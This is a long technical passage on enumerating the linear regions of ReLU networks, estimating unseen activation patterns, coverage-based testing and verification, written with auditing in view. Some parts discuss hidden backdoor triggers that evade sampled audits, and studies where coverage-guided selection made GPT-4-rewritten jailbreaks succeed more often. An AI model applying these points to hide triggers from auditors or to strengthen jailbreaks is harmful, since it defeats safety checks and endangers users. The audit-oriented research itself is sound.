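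                    add q to found and to queue
    return found
```

For a box or any other convex domain, the auditor adds the domain's own inequalities to every linear program and never flips them.

The walk finds every region of a convex domain because a straight line between any two points stays inside the domain. If we shift the line slightly so that it never crosses two borders at the same place, it passes from region to region one flip at a time. Every region is therefore connected to the starting one by a chain of single flips, and the walk follows all such chains. The argument fails if the domain is in several pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) saves work by walking only through the regions that touch the boundary between a system's safe and unsafe states, and proves that the walk finds all of these regions if the boundary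 is connected.

Listing the regions exactly requires one linear program per unit for every region. Gaines and Bi's largest complete runs used networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, which had about 5.03 million regions on average. With 64 units, one such network requires about 320 million linear programs.

Most of those programs find no neighbouring region. Gaines and Bi prove that a region in a network with $d$ inputs has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. The proof adds the units one at a time, finishing with the last layer. Suppose the boundary on which a new unit switches consists of $s$ flat pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, which adds $s$ regions. The number of borders grows by $s$, plus one for every old border that the new boundary cuts in two. These cuts lie where pieces of the new boundary meet, so they are the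 borders in a similar division of the boundary, which has one dimension fewer. If the theorem holds in $d-1$ dimensions, there are at most $(d-1)s$ of these cuts. The new unit therefore adds at most $s + (d-1)s = ds$ borders along with its $s$ regions, so the network never has more than $d$ borders per region. Each border separates two regions, so a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average.

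In the earlier example with 13 regions, the three lines cut each other into 9 segments. The ring adds 6 pieces and cuts 6 of those segments in two, making 21 borders in total. The average region has $2 \times 21 / 13 \approx 3.2$ neighbours, below the limit of 4.

In the five-input networks with 64 units, regions had a measured average of 9.8 neighbours, so about 54 of the 64 linear programs for a typical region only confirm that a unit is redundant. The theorem does not identify those units in advance, so it does not shorten the basic algorithm. It does limit the rest of the work, because the program looks up only about ten neighbours per region in its record of what it has found, even if the network has thousands of units. It also shows how much work a faster way of finding borders could avoid.

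The walk crosses only borders where a single unit flips, so it fails on the six-unit network from the beginning. Starting from 110110, the wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal, the linear programs find two borders. Flipping unit 1 leads to 010110, and flipping unit 4 leads to 110010. Both regions end at the horizontal axis, where several units switch together. If we loosen the inequality of unit 2 there, the inequalities of units 3 and 5 still keep the point from crossing $y = 0$, so the test marks unit 2 as redundant. The same happens with units 3 and 5. The walk therefore stops after finding three of the seven patterns and misses the lower half of the plane.

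Gaines and Bi assume that such coincidences don't occur, but some networks are designed to have them. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists regions to prove that a controlled system, such as a robot, always settles back to rest. Its networks compute a kind of energy that must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. This forces a corner of the division to lie exactly at the resting point, usually with many borders running through it. The program flips all units that share a border at the same time. On the six-unit network, this rule lets the walk cross the horizontal axis and find all five regions with nonzero area.

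### Splitting the domain unit by unit

The other approach starts with the whole domain as a single region and adds the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. A region splits in two if the hyperplane on which the new unit switches crosses it. Otherwise, the region stays whole because the unit has the same state throughout it.

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) describes this scheme for one layer, then applies it inside every region of that layer to handle the next. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also keeps a known point of each region, called a witness. Evaluating the next unit at the witness shows that one of the two sides exists, so only the other side needs to be tested with a linear program.

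```
split(region, pattern, witness, k):
    if k is greater than the number of units:
        output pattern
        return
    g ← affine function that unit k receives under pattern
    side ← on if g(witness) > 0, otherwise off
    split(region on that side, pattern + side, witness, k + 1)
    if a linear program finds a point w of region on the other side:
        split(region on other side, pattern + other side, w, k + 1)

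split(domain, empty pattern, any point of the domain, 1)
```

Completeness follows by induction. Suppose that after $k$ units every input in the domain belongs to a region on the list. The next unit is either on or off for each input, and the program keeps each side that contains any inputs, so every input still belongs to a listed region. After the last unit, the list therefore covers the domain.

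Every region on an intermediate list contains a witness with a complete pattern, so it leads to at least one region on the final list. The number of linear programs is therefore at most the number of units times the final number of regions, the same limit as for the walk. In practice it is lower, because the intermediate lists are much shorter than the final one. For example, one layer of 16 units with 5 inputs has 6,885 regions. The walk solves $16 \times 6{,}885 = 110{,}160$ linear programs. Splitting solves one for each region on each intermediate list, for a total of 14,892 by the one-layer formula.

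Splitting also needs less memory and divides easily among processors. The walk must store every pattern it has found, or it would keep revisiting the same regions. Splitting can write each finished pattern to disk and clear it from memory, and once two regions have separated, they can be processed independently. A refinement of the walk called reverse search also avoids the memory problem, by assigning each region a single parent from which the program may enter it, but Drammis and colleagues cite tests in which splitting was usually much faster. Yarbrough and colleagues combine the two approaches. They split layer by layer, but inside each region of the previous layer they walk from piece to piece. They use a program for computing convex hulls to find all of a piece's borders at once, instead of solving one linear program per unit. They report running more than 150 times faster than competing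 tools.

Yuan Wang's version, in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, then merges neighbouring regions that have the same formula, an extra step that an auditor would leave out.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that layer-by-layer splitting takes time at most $n^{Ld}$ times a polynomial in the size of the network, where the network has $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of at most $n$ units each. For four layers of 16 units and five inputs, $n^{Ld}$ is $16^{20}$, or about $10^{24}$. The networks of that shape that Gaines and Bi trained had only about five million regions, so the bound is little help in predicting how long an ordinary network will take.

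### Handing the network to an optimiser

Serra and colleagues describe the entire network as one system of constraints and let commercial software search it. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Here each unit gets a variable $z$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, together with two non-negative numbers: its output $h$, and a number $\bar h$ that records how far below zero its total lies when it is off. If $w \cdot v + b$ is the total that the unit receives from the previous layer's outputs $v$, the constraints are

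$$w \cdot v + b = h - \bar h, \qquad h \le Mz, \qquad \bar h \le M(1 - z),$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any value the unit can reach on the domain. If $z = 1$, the last constraint forces $\bar h$ to zero, and the unit passes on its total. If $z = 0$, the output is zero and the total cannot be positive. Every combination of $z$ values that satisfies all the constraints at once is the pattern of some input, apart from one complication.

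When a unit's total is exactly zero, the constraints allow both values of $z$, although the unit counts as off. Inputs on a border could therefore produce patterns that do not exist. Serra and colleagues add a variable $f$ that cannot exceed the output of any unit marked as on, maximize $f$, and count only patterns for which $f$ is positive. This removes the false patterns but keeps thin regions. On a box around the origin, the program would find all seven patterns of the six-unit network, including the two that occur only on the horizontal axis.

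The software uses branch and bound. It fixes some of the $z$ variables, lets the rest take fractional values, and abandons the branch if this easier problem has no solution. Serra and colleagues keep it running after it finds the first pattern until it has accounted for every branch, so the list is complete. The number of steps per region has no useful limit. If the software fixes units in a late layer before those in an early one, it may follow a branch for a long time before it finds that no input fits. Fixing the units strictly in layer order would avoid this, but would amount to splitting the domain unit by unit.

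Serra and colleagues counted regions for digit-reading networks with 784 inputs and 22 units split between two hidden layers, on a machine with 40 processors. The median time ranged from about half a second, with 1 unit in the first layer and 21 in the second, to nearly three days, with 19 in the first and 3 in the second. With 11 units in each layer, it was about nine hours.

This method lets an auditor add further conditions, such as an output above some limit, and the software will skip every branch that cannot meet them. If the auditor only needs a list of all regions, the method has no clear advantage over splitting.

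### Corners and slices

Some programs keep track of a region's corners instead of its inequalities. They evaluate each new unit at every corner, and the unit's boundary cuts any edge whose two ends give opposite signs. This method suits graphics processors well. Yarbrough and colleagues describe a version by Arturs Berzins as highly parallel, but they could not use it because they needed the inequalities. The number of corners also becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. A box with 5 inputs has 32 corners before any unit has cut it, and one with 784 inputs has $2^{784}$.

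The geometry is much simpler on a slice. Along a line, each region is an interval, and a program can find where the next unit switches by solving one equation in one unknown. Qi and colleagues used this method to count regions exactly for networks with up to 384 units. On a plane, regions are polygons, which a program can cut by following their edges.

### Where rounding errors enter

The completeness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but Gaines and Bi, Drammis and colleagues, and Serra and colleagues used commercial solvers that work with rounded numbers and accept points that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, often around a millionth. An enumeration can therefore list regions that don't exist or miss real ones.

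An enumeration can list a region that does not exist when two regions that should not overlap seem to share a point. Drammis and colleagues test for a witness using non-strict inequalities for both on and off, so a point exactly on a border counts as both. This is harmless for most networks, but in the six-unit network, points with $y = 0$ would count as evidence that units 2 and 3 can both be on, which is impossible.

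Stargalla and colleagues give a test that is exact even in such cases. They treat every inequality as including equality, and solve one linear program for each unit that should be on, maximizing that unit's total. The pattern occurs exactly when the inequalities have a solution and every one of these maxima is positive. If the maxima are all positive, then for each on unit there is a point that satisfies the inequalities and makes that unit's total positive. The average of these points satisfies all the conditions, with every on unit strictly above zero. A splitting program that used this test would list thin regions correctly, but it would have to solve more linear programs.

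An auditor can easily catch invented regions afterwards by running the network on each listed region's witness and comparing the resulting pattern with the one on the list. This check can't detect a missing region, because the list contains no witness for it.

Gaines and Bi appear to have missed a few regions. For a network with one layer, the binomial formula gives the correct total, which is 697 regions for 16 units and 3 inputs. They report an average of 696.80 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is consistent with four runs finding 697 regions and one finding 696. With 5 inputs, the average is 6,884.87 instead of 6,885. Rounding is the most likely cause, although Gaines and Bi loosen each inequality to reduce such errors. Missing one region in several thousand hardly affects the average, but it leaves the list incomplete, and there is no formula for deeper networks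 that would reveal the omission.

Missing one region can also make a program miss others, and the two methods differ in which ones. Suppose two units switch on nearly parallel hyperplanes, with a very thin slab between them. Loosening one inequality lets the point move only as far as the other hyperplane, and if the gap is below the solver's tolerance, the test reports no border. The walk then misses the slab and may miss everything behind it, just as it missed the lower half of the plane in the six-unit network. Yarbrough and colleagues skip a new region if the largest ball that fits inside it is too small. This keeps out false regions but can discard a real slab, and the walk then does not continue through it to the other side. A splitting program that misses a region loses only that region and the pieces later units would have cut it into.

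A simple consistency check would expose some of these errors. Every border of a listed region should lead to another listed region or to the edge of the domain, so an auditor could produce the list by splitting and then apply the walk's border test to each entry. A guarantee would require exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the lengths of the numerators and denominators grow only polynomially with the size of the network, so exact arithmetic is possible in principle, but it would make each linear program considerably slower.

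Even a perfect list describes the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program also rounds. Near where several borders meet, rounding can put two units on the wrong sides of their thresholds and produce a pattern that is impossible in exact arithmetic. An auditor who compares patterns from the running program with the list should expect occasional mismatches of this kind.

### The largest networks so far

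Gaines and Bi's complete lists make it possible to test Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of $N^d/d!$ regions. Gaines and Bi's networks with four layers of 16 units, trained to separate three clusters of points, had the following averages over the whole input space.

| Inputs | Estimate for 64 units | Regions found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,128 |
| 3 | 43,691 | about 54,900 |
| 4 | 699,051 | about 624,000 |
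| 5 | 8,947,849 | about 5,030,000 |

The estimate comes from an argument about random weights, but it is within a factor of two for these trained networks. An auditor with a small network can use it to judge whether enumerating its regions is worthwhile.

The five-input runs were near the limit of what Gaines and Bi could do. They used 32 processors for up to 12 hours on their largest networks. If a run with 320 million linear programs took the full 12 hours, each processor solved about 230 of them a second.

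Gaines and Bi also tried a network that predicts California house prices from 8 inputs, with 128 units in a single layer, and stopped the search at 8 million regions, before it was finished. The binomial formula gives about 1.53 trillion regions for the full input space, so the search had covered about one in 190,000. At 230 linear programs a second on each of 32 processors, the walk would take roughly 800 years, and splitting would take nearly 90. Storing the patterns at one bit per unit would take about 24 terabytes. A box of realistic house data would contain fewer regions, but the search did not measure how many. They also stopped at 8 million regions for the last two layers of an image classifier, which have 64 units each, where they treated ten intermediate values as the inputs.

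Balestriero and LeCun report only 386,566 regions for a random network with the same 8 inputs and one layer of 128 units, and present this as the complete division. The whole input space of such a network should again have about 1.53 trillion regions, so this cannot be the full count. Either the count covers a small bounded part of the space that the paper does not specify, or the program missed nearly all of the regions. The result is therefore not good evidence that every region of a 128-unit network can be listed.

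Drammis and colleagues produced longer lists by using more processors and a method better suited to images. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 units to recognise 15 classes of handwritten characters in pictures of 14 by 14 to 28 by 28 pixels, and listed every region in the box of possible pictures. The inputs far outnumber the units, so nearly every on/off combination of the first layer occurs, and the program tries all of them, up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. It assigns each combination to whichever of 99 processors is free, and that processor splits the region by the units of the second layer.

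Computing time grew in proportion to the number of regions, which exceeded 100 million in the largest networks. For one network with 15 units per layer, each first-layer combination took about 43 seconds on average, so all 32,768 combinations take about 16 days of computing, or about four hours when split among 99 processors. The times varied widely because when more units are on in a first-layer region, the second layer receives more independent values and cuts the region into more pieces. Dividing the work evenly in advance would have left some processors idle.

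Adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the time by about ten, while larger pictures made much less difference. If that rate held up to two layers of 64 units, which is still a tiny network, going from 15 to 64 units per layer would take 24.5 such steps. The 100 million regions would become about $3 \times 10^{32}$, and the same 99 processors would need on the order of $10^{21}$ years. This rate comes from only three widths, and the growth might slow, but even tripling at each step would give about $5 \times 10^{19}$ regions.

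| Network | Inputs | Regions | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra and colleagues: 22 units in two layers | 784, in a box | at most 4.2 million | yes |
| Gaines and Bi: four layers of 16 | 5, whole space | about 5 million | yes, apart from possible rounding losses |
| Drammis and colleagues: two layers of 15 | 196 to 784, in a box | over 100 million | yes, with the same caveat |
| Gaines and Bi: one layer of 128 | 8, whole space | about 1.53 trillion | no, stopped at 8 million |

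Drammis and colleagues believed in 2024 that their networks were the largest anyone had enumerated. The main advance since then has been in speed. In the image networks, two more units per layer make enumeration take ten times as long, so the 150-fold gain that Yarbrough and colleagues report would allow about four more units per layer if it carried over. Faster programs help most with networks that have few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. In these networks, the number of regions grows only as a fixed power of the number of units, so a 150-fold gain with three inputs would allow a network about five times as large.

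## Sampling patterns and estimating what was missed

If a network is too large to enumerate, an auditor can run it on many inputs, record the distinct activation patterns, and stop when new ones become rare. Each input requires one run of the network instead of a series of linear programs, and the method works on networks of any size. Sampling does not prove that the list is complete, so the auditor needs to know what kinds of pattern are likely to be missing.

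### Sampling finds the large regions

Balestriero and LeCun compared the two approaches on single layers with random weights. They listed the regions with their splitting program, then drew random inputs for as long as the program had run. They repeated the sampling five times and averaged the results.

| Inputs | Units | Regions enumerated | Regions sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 127 |
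| 2 | 256 | 631 | 611 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,107 | 866 |
| 4 | 128 | 4,271 | 3,288 |
| 4 | 256 | 95,954 | 70,635 |
| 8 | 64 | 8,396 | 2,875 |
| 8 | 128 | 386,566 | 136,748 |

With two inputs, sampling found at least 96% of the listed regions. With four it found about 75%, and with eight about 35%. The number of units made little difference.

These shares assume that the enumeration was complete. That is doubtful, because its counts are far below those from the binomial formula, which gives 8,257 regions for the first row instead of 127. The shares are correct if the program and the samples covered the same small part of the space, but if the program missed regions, sampling found a smaller share than the table shows.

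The decline with more inputs follows from the probability of missing a region. If a region takes up a share $p$ of the domain, $n$ random points all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. For a 95% chance of hitting it, the auditor needs about $3/p$ points. A region one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction takes up 1% of a two-dimensional domain, so the auditor needs about 300 points. In eight dimensions, the same region takes up one part in 100 million, and the auditor needs about 300 million points. A linear program takes about as long to find a small region as a large one. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that sampling is efficient for finding only the large regions, but that the computation needed to find the small ones too grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

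An auditor can also sample from real data instead of drawing points evenly from a box. The chance of finding a region then depends on how often real inputs fall in it, not on its volume. This avoids using most of the samples on noise, but regions that real inputs seldom reach are hard to find, even if they are large.

### Estimating the chance of a new pattern

The patterns that appear only once in a sample can help estimate how much the sample missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working on German ciphers. They wanted to estimate the total probability of everything a sample has not shown, which statisticians now call the missing mass. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

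The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input has a new pattern is the number of patterns seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If 1,000 inputs produce 60 distinct patterns, and 12 of these occur only once, the estimate is $12/1000$, or 1.2%.

To see why this works, we can take each of the 1,000 inputs out in turn and ask whether its pattern appears among the other 999. It is missing from the others exactly when it occurred once in the full sample. So 12 of the 1,000 inputs would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, which is a direct measurement of how often one more input brings a new pattern. In symbols, if pattern $j$ has probability $p_j$ and $U$ patterns occur once among $n$ samples, then

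$$\text{average of } \frac{U}{n} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{average missing mass} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n}.$$

The two differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

To get an upper limit on the missing mass as well as an estimate, an auditor can freeze the list and run fresh inputs. If none of $m$ fresh inputs has a pattern that is not on the list, the missing mass is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. For a million inputs, that limit is about three in a million.

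The limit holds only for inputs drawn independently from the distribution the auditor sampled. Users may make requests unlike those in the test set, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Even if the distribution stays the same, a missing mass of one in a million means about 1,000 inputs with unlisted patterns in every billion.

The missing mass also does not determine how many patterns are missing. The 12 patterns seen once in the example could come from a group of 33 patterns with a probability of one in 1,000 each, about 12 of which the sample would have missed. They could equally come from 12 million patterns with a probability of one in a billion each, nearly all of them unseen. The number of patterns seen twice would help tell these two cases apart, but it could not distinguish 12 million patterns at one in a billion from 12 billion at one in a trillion. *Confidence Intervals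 for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that existing results on the missing mass cover only the total, and derives limits for the individual unseen events. Such limits still concern how probable an unseen pattern is, and no statistic of this kind can show what the network does on the inputs that produce it.

This last gap matters most for a safety audit. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with an ordinary program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being that number. After a million random tests, the auditor has probably seen one path a million times and the other never. No path has occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. This estimate is off by less than one part in a billion, but it doesn't help against someone who knows the number. A trigger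 deliberately hidden in a neural network can likewise occupy a tiny region, and a sampled list may look complete without it.

A better estimator would not remove the problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to have a ratio to the true value that approaches one as the sample grows. An auditor can learn that the missing mass is small, but not, in general, whether it is one in a billion or exactly zero.

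### Coverage criteria from software testing

A tester can search for inputs that put the network into new states instead of waiting for rare patterns to turn up. Software engineers have long done this by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, and writing more tests to reach the rest. Pei and colleagues found that code coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks, because in most of the systems they tried, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units.

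They proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of tests $T$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of units whose output exceeds } t \text{ for at least one input in } T}{\text{total number of units}}.$$

Their program starts from an unlabelled input and several networks trained for the same task. It repeatedly adjusts the input to make one network disagree with the others and to raise the output of a unit that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement means at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. On 15 networks with 132,057 units in total, the program found about one such input per second on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The generated inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage (the share of units activated by at least one test) than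 the same number of random inputs.

Tests can reach full neuron coverage while missing most of a network's patterns. In the six-unit network, the inputs $x=1, y=3$ and $x=1, y=-1$ have the patterns 110110 and 101001. Together they turn on every unit, so these two tests give 100% coverage at a threshold of zero but visit only two of the seven patterns. Larger networks can be almost as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage, and reports finding further corner-case behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

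Later criteria ask for more.

| Criterion | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| Multisection coverage | bring each unit's output into every one of $k$ bands of its range in training |
| Boundary coverage | push each unit's output outside that range |
| Top-$k$ patterns | produce new combinations of the $k$ most active units in each layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | switch a unit by switching just one unit in the layer before |
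| $t$-way combinations | produce every on/off combination of every $t$ units in a layer |

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced sign-sign coverage and proved that neuron coverage is a weaker requirement than sign-sign coverage. The criterion in the last row of the table covers on/off combinations of $t$ units in a layer. With $t = 1$, the tests have to turn each unit on and off, and with $t$ equal to the width of the layer, they have to produce every on/off string, which means every activation pattern of that layer. A layer of 128 units has 32,512 combinations to cover for pairs and about 2.7 million for triples. Some of these may be impossible, and only a method like linear programming can show which.

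*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. A fuzzer changes inputs at random, keeps any changed input that leads to a new internal state, and then changes that input further. This can reach states that independent sampling would almost never find. But each new input depends on earlier ones, so the Good-Turing estimate, which is the only guarantee independent sampling offers, no longer applies.

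### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Several groups tested this, and most of their results were discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided fuzzer. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), this raised coverage but did not improve the networks' quality. The fuzzer was also less effective than projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The 2022 paper also describes an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who added higher neuron coverage as a second objective for this attack and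 found that doing so harmed the attack.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the earlier successes mostly to the search for errors rather than to coverage. Coverage criteria divide the possible internal states into very many small cells. Inputs crafted to fool the network exist almost everywhere among these cells, while natural inputs are sparse, so a search for errors will find them wherever it looks. DeepXplore is open to this objection because it searches for disagreements and for units not yet activated at the same time.

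One response was to design a better measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) lists eight requirements for a coverage criterion and proposes Neural Coverage, which adds up how much the outputs in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Two tests that give a unit the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors responded by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. These four tests score 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of images 20 times, the lowest score was up to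 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. A plain count of distinct activation patterns never falls when tests are added and does not depend on their order, and the Good-Turing estimate gives it a rough stopping rule.

Kim and colleagues also answer part of the criticism of coverage, arguing that a weak link between coverage and faults does not show that coverage fails to measure breadth. A test set made up entirely of strange cases may reveal many faults while covering little, just as a single test that crashes a program may run only a few of its lines. They add that nearly all studies count only deliberately crafted inputs as faults, and leave out ordinary misclassified inputs and mistakes in how developers built or trained the network. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of how varied a test set is, but it gives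 an auditor no reason to think that high coverage makes a hidden fault unlikely.

### Coverage in language models

Language models are so large that many of the criteria become impractical. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five criteria on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They ruled out multisection and boundary coverage because finding each unit's normal range would require running all the training data through the model. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They also had to set the neuron coverage threshold by hand, from 0.1 for one model to 50 for another.

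They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce harmful answers that it should refuse. In the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by 3.2% on average and the jailbreaks by 15.2%. In a small trial, they also had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks over five rounds. In the last round, choosing the starting points by coverage produced 32 successful attacks, compared with 12 when they were chosen at random.

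In a later study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) added a control that affects how to interpret these results. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of small changes to the letters or words, one that caused errors and one that did not. Adding either set raised coverage, and the difference between them averaged only about 0.3 percentage points. For one boundary criterion on Llama-type models, harmless changes raised coverage by 21.8 points and harmful ones by 22.6, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

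The two studies are compatible if coverage responds more to unusual text than to failure. The jailbreaks that Zhou and colleagues used contain elaborate templates and instructions, so they differ greatly from ordinary queries in their text as well as their effect. The largest rise in attention-layer neuron coverage, 24%, occurred in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training and no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues mention the unusual templates as a possible reason for the higher coverage.

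Ren and colleagues found coverage more useful for judging variety. In 44 of 56 comparisons, the criteria ranked a varied set of texts above sets made by slightly altering a few of them. They took this test from the Neural Coverage study. Kim and colleagues dispute its premise, because texts that a human reader sees as near-copies may be quite different to the network. Coverage also helped a little in generating tests. Among 10,000 altered texts, random changes produced 1,589 errors. Guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that chance could explain. Guidance by three criteria together produced 2,045 and took about four and a half minutes of extra computing.

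They also averaged each unit's output over all the tokens in a text, which would tend to hide a brief abnormality. In a text of 128 tokens, an extreme value at one token has less than 1% of the weight in the average.

It remains difficult to choose how finely to record the internal state. At the lowest threshold that Ren and colleagues used, 5,000 ordinary texts already covered every unit of the language model BERT, so further tests could not increase coverage. Finer records can make every input look new. Zhou and colleagues recorded only the most active unit in each layer, which is far less information than a full activation pattern. Even so, 1,500 queries produced 1,500 different patterns in the attention layers of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Because each pattern occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next query produces a new one is 100%. Adding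 the 500 paraphrases produced 495 more patterns, and adding the 500 jailbreaks instead produced 499.

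## Checking the regions, and proving a property without listing them

Within a region the network computes a single affine function, so a linear program can decide whether any input in that region breaks a rule. The program's constraints are the region's inequalities, the limits of the domain, and the conditions that make an output a violation. Solving it either finds an input that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. If the list of regions is complete and no region contains a violation, the network obeys the rule on the whole domain.

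### One square, two regions

In the six-unit network, let $x$ and $y$ both lie between 1 and 3. Only two of the seven patterns occur in this square: 110110, where $y > x$ and the answer is $-x$, and 110010, where $y \le x$ and the answer is $-y$. Suppose the rule is that the output must never exceed $-\tfrac12$. For the first region, the linear program is

$$\text{maximise } -x \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 \le x \le 3, \quad 1 \le y \le 3, \quad y \ge x.$$

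The maximum is $-1$, at $x = 1$. The second region also has a maximum of $-1$, so the rule holds.

The network breaks a different rule, that the output must never fall below $-2$. Minimising $-x$ over the first region gives $-3$ at $x = y = 3$. Linear programs cannot use strict inequalities, and this corner belongs to the other region. But the function is continuous, so nearby points inside the first region also break the rule. At $x = 2.8$, $y = 2.9$, the output is $-2.8$. The auditor can confirm this by running the network, without trusting the solver.

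The same region also contains $x = 1.5$, $y = 2$, where the output of $-1.5$ is acceptable. One region can therefore contain both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, so running the network on one input from each region is not enough to check it. In a classifier, the predicted class changes wherever two of the network's outputs are equal, which can happen inside a region. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a network with 20 units in one layer that separates two classes of points in a square. The square contains 91 regions. A straight piece of the class boundary crosses some of them, and the prediction is constant within each of the others.

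Xu and colleagues check each region as they move from one to the next, so they can stop at the first violation. They let the user choose the calculation, because many common questions become convex problems once the pattern is fixed. For example, finding the nearest input with a different class means minimising a distance subject to linear inequalities. Some rules need no optimisation. To check that an output never falls as a certain input rises, the auditor only needs the sign of that input's coefficient in each region.

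### A list with no rule

Even a complete list can't show whether a network is faulty without a rule for what counts as a fault. The six-unit network answers $-x$ when $y$ is greater than $x$, and whether that is a fault depends on what the answer is for. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full inventory might expose dangers nobody had thought to test for, but someone would still have to recognise the dangerous entry among millions of formulas.

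An auditor can sometimes check a network against a trusted older one instead of a rule. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, adapt an enumeration method to check whether two networks are equivalent. Once the patterns of both networks are fixed, the difference between their outputs is affine, so a linear program can find where it is largest. The auditor only has to specify how much disagreement is acceptable. This works for a compressed or slightly revised network, but it misses any fault that the two versions share.

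An auditor with neither a rule nor a reference could look for unusual regions. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data points have more neighbours on average than regions without any. A region with few neighbours is therefore a little more likely to be one that ordinary inputs never reach. However, five million regions will usually far outnumber the data points, so looking for regions that ordinary inputs never reach would flag most of the list. It might be more useful to rank regions by how steep their formulas are, or by how much those formulas differ from the ones in neighbouring regions, and have a person inspect the extremes. Someone who deliberately hides a fault in a network could still give the faulty region an ordinary-looking formula.

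### Bounds that cover many patterns at once

Listing every region is usually wasteful if the auditor only wants to know whether a particular rule holds. Verifiers, programs that prove or refute such rules, compute limits on the output that are valid for many patterns at once.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest limits. It uses the lowest and highest value of each input to calculate the lowest and highest total that each unit can receive. In the square from 1 to 3, units 1 and 2 receive between 1 and 3 and are always on. Unit 3 receives between $-3$ and $-1$ and is always off. Unit 4 receives $y - x$, which lies between $-2$ and $2$, so it could be on or off. Unit 5 is always on and unit 6 is always off. Five of the six units are stable, meaning they keep the same state over the whole domain. Patterns can differ only in the unstable units, so $k$ unstable units allow at most $2^k$ patterns.

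The output is unit 4 minus unit 5. Unit 4 outputs at most 2 and unit 5 at least 1, so this single calculation proves that the output is at most 1 in both regions. It does not prove the limit of $-\tfrac12$, because it treats the two units as independent. Unit 4 can output 2 only when $y = 3$, and unit 5 then outputs 3. Plate and colleagues note that interval limits ignore such dependencies and can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

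A better bound keeps the dependence on the inputs. Between $-2$ and $2$, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies on or below the straight line $(z+2)/2$. Putting $z = y - x$ into this line gives

$$\text{output} \;\le\; \frac{y - x + 2}{2} - y \;=\; \frac{2 - x - y}{2} \;\le\; 0.$$

This bound is tighter than 1 but still too high, so the verifier splits the domain on unit 4. If unit 4 is on, the output is $(y - x) - y = -x$. If it is off, the output is $-y$. Both are at most $-1$, which is below $-\tfrac12$, so the proof is complete.

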